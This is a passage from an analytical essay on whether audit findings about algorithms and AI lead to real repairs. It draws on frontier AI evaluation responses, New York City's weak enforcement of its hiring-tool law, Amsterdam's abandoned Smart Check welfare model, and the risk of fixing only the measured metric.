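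*r* × *d* = 25/179 ≈ 14%

| If companies document this share of their actions | they acted on this share of the findings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

The count is therefore compatible with anything from widespread neglect to a fix for every finding. The last row seems far-fetched, because companies would have to keep quiet about, or fail to attribute, six out of every seven repairs that could have improved their reputation. But *d* is probably well below 100%. Brundage and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind typically did not name its outside assessors. A repair it made after an outside assessor's tests might therefore not count as an attributed response.

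*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of AI risk disclosure by the world's largest companies, had the same problem. It relied on public documents and concluded that it had probably underestimated what companies do. The researchers wrote to the 178 companies for which they had contact details and asked them for corrections. They suggest using surveys and interviews to find unpublished measures, and incident reports or enforcement records as independent evidence. Similar work on even a sample of the 154 findings would give a rough estimate of *d*.

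Conversely, a documented mitigation may not work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Users therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released version was safe. Transformer adds that companies have no obligation to listen to the institute.

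Casper and colleagues find little public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. They compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for giving auditors access, responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up. Casper had argued for wider auditor access before this study, so the recommendation is unsurprising, but it addresses a real weakness. If developers had to answer each significant finding by a set date, outsiders would no longer have to guess what silence meant. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar of large platforms, although X used its published answers to decline several recommendations.

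### A state audit of New York City's enforcement

DCWP, the city agency that enforces New York's hiring law, can fine employers who break it. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the agency used that power between July 2023 and June 2025. The report, published on 2 December 2025, found enforcement ineffective.

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and carried out many of those published in New York, so they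 have an interest in how strictly the city interprets the law.

If all 17 problems were real violations, and DCWP's one was among them, the agency's review detected about 6% of them. This figure is rough because the state auditors called the problems "potential" and nobody has ruled on them. The 17 problems also cannot be used to estimate non-compliance across the city, because one company could account for several and the review covered only companies that had posted an audit. Most of the employers the Cornell students checked had posted nothing.

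DLA Piper reports that the agency did not follow its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether an employer had broken the law. The companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had already published.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). State auditors tested the system by phoning 311, the city's general help line. In 75% of the test calls, operators misrouted the complaint, so it never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

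Lost calls only partly explain why there were so few complaints. Even if both complaints had come by phone, a 75% loss rate would imply only about eight attempts to complain in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Many applicants probably don't know that software scored them, particularly if the employer has ignored its duty to tell them. Cunningham and Witt (2026) similarly write in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that structured reviews are often the only way to detect non-compliance.

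The agency had nevertheless treated the low number of complaints as reassuring. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in June 2025 that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". She also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. These limits reasonably explain the weak enforcement, but they also mean the agency should have consulted the technology office more often.

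In its response to the Comptroller, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, closer review of bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to investigate fully the potential violations the state auditors had found, saying only that it might look at some of them.

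The agency agreed to improve its procedures but left most of the specific cases open. A smoother complaints system will help applicants who already suspect something, but it will do little about employers whose applicants never suspect anything. The rejected recommendations would have reached those employers.

The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took office in early 2026. The mayor has expanded the agency's budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's plan for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws. Hoodline reports that a bill before the City Council would create an office to receive complaints about unlawful uses of AI and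 recommend enforcement.

All this gives the agency more capacity, but it doesn't mean that any audit has been corrected or any penalty imposed. In August 2026 Cunningham and Witt were still advising employers on what might happen "if DCWP implements the audit's recommendations". A good check would be for the state auditors to phone 311 again and review another 32 companies.

### The welfare model that Amsterdam dropped

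Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and picked out those that caseworkers should investigate for errors or fraud. The city also tested the model and had the power to stop it, which it did. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, recounts the model's history and was written after the city gave reporters access to the model and its results.

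The city took more care than most. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Officials consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project. Officials also tested the model for bias before using it.

In that early test, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. In response, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less while the model learned. The disparity then shrank on the historical data, and the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023.

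In the pilot, the bias reappeared in a different direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often than others. The pilot also did not show that Smart Check was better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the project that November, after the city spent about half a million euros on it.

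The reweighting had corrected the number the developers were watching, but the correction did not last. One likely reason is that the model had learned from some 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases because something looked suspicious, so the cases were not a fair sample of everyone who applies. A correction that balanced the errors in one group of people would not necessarily balance them in another.

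Smart Check is an encouraging but unusual case. The city tested its own system, so outsiders had to trust it to report the result honestly. It did not yet rely on the model in its daily work, which made stopping much easier than withdrawing a product that hundreds of customers use. Amsterdam also had strong political reasons for caution, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud a few years earlier, partly with the help of an algorithm. Dropping the model did not make the old process fair, since caseworkers still decided whom to investigate.

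### Five conditions for a repair

The cases differ in who had to act and what could make them act. The table compares the cases on five conditions that might lead from a finding to a repair.

| Condition | Face analysis | Frontier AI findings | New York's agency | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named responsible party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A specific defect | Yes | Yes | Yes, though many were only potential violations | Yes |
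| Power to compel a change or halt use | No | One binding action | No; the agency could decline | Yes, held by the city |
| A deadline | No | No general rule | None reported | A decision after the pilot |
| A re-test by someone else | Yes | No general rule | Not yet | No; the city ran the pilot |
| What followed | Errors fell sharply | A documented response to 25 of 179 findings | New procedures promised, most cases left open | The city dropped the model |

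The best evidence suggests that audit findings lead to change when someone has the power to enforce them. In the Gujarat experiment, the plants with the most to fear from the regulator accounted for most of the fall in pollution. Judges who excluded DNA results stopped prosecutors from using the software's output in those cases, whether or not its developer agreed. When an auditor can only recommend changes, the auditee can choose the ones that suit it, as DCWP did.

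But the face analysis companies improved their products without anyone forcing them to. Retraining on better data was fairly cheap, and it made the products more accurate for every customer. The power to force a repair probably matters most when the repair costs money, slows a launch or exposes the owner to lawsuits.

The evidence for naming a responsible party is weaker. *Gender Shades* suggests that naming helps, but five companies are a small sample. The findings that Casper and colleagues tracked all concerned an identifiable model or developer, and most still had no documented response, so naming alone is not enough to produce a public answer. Public attention may explain part of the difference. Journalists around the world covered *Gender Shades*, while developers today can expect a steady stream of evaluation reports that few people outside the field will read.

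All four cases involved a specific defect, so comparing them can't show how much having one contributed to change. But a repair is hard to imagine without one. A company can act on "your error rate for this group is 35%", and someone else can check the result, whereas almost any response could satisfy a recommendation to "strengthen governance".

Deadlines plausibly help get audit findings acted on, but this is almost untested. They make delay visible and set the point at which silence counts as a refusal. None of these cases allows a comparison between a finding that had a deadline and a similar one that did not. X must correct its advertising archive by early 2027, but a regulator is behind that deadline, so even a success would not show how much the date itself contributed.

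There is good evidence that a second test by someone outside the company reveals whether a repair worked. Raji and Buolamwini, for example, measured a much higher error rate than IBM did. It is less certain whether the prospect of a re-test makes companies repair more. The unannounced checks in Gujarat suggest that it does, but they were only one of four changes made there.

### Repairing the tested number or the system

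An auditee can meet all five conditions and still improve only the number that the auditor measured. For example, a hypothetical employer's hiring tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. The employer wants to raise the ratio to 0.80 and has two simple ways to do so.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
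| Select 50 more women | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Reject 63 more men | 437 | 350 | 0.80 |

The next audit would report the same ratio in both cases, but in the last row no woman is better off. Neither change shows that the tool has become better at recognising good candidates, and its poor recognition of them may have been the real fault.

Face analysis had a milder version of the problem. The companies had improved at guessing gender on the same photographs that the first audit used. Police forces use a different function, matching a face to a person in a database. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, it found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Amazon had objected to the 2019 audit of gender guessing partly because guessing gender and matching faces are separate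 tasks. The objection was sound, and for the same reason, a company's better gender scores would not have shown that its face matching was fair.

Amsterdam tested its repaired model on new applicants instead of retesting it on the old cases, and so found that the repair had failed. The revised health-risk algorithm did much better in the manufacturer's data, but a hospital would still need to check whether sicker patients then got places in its care programme.

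A re-test should repeat the original measurement, to show whether the known defect is gone, and add cases the auditee has not seen. It should also measure at least one outcome that matters to the people affected and that the developers did not tune the system to improve. For a hiring tool, that could be who gets a job offer, and for a welfare model, it could be how many people face an investigation that finds nothing.
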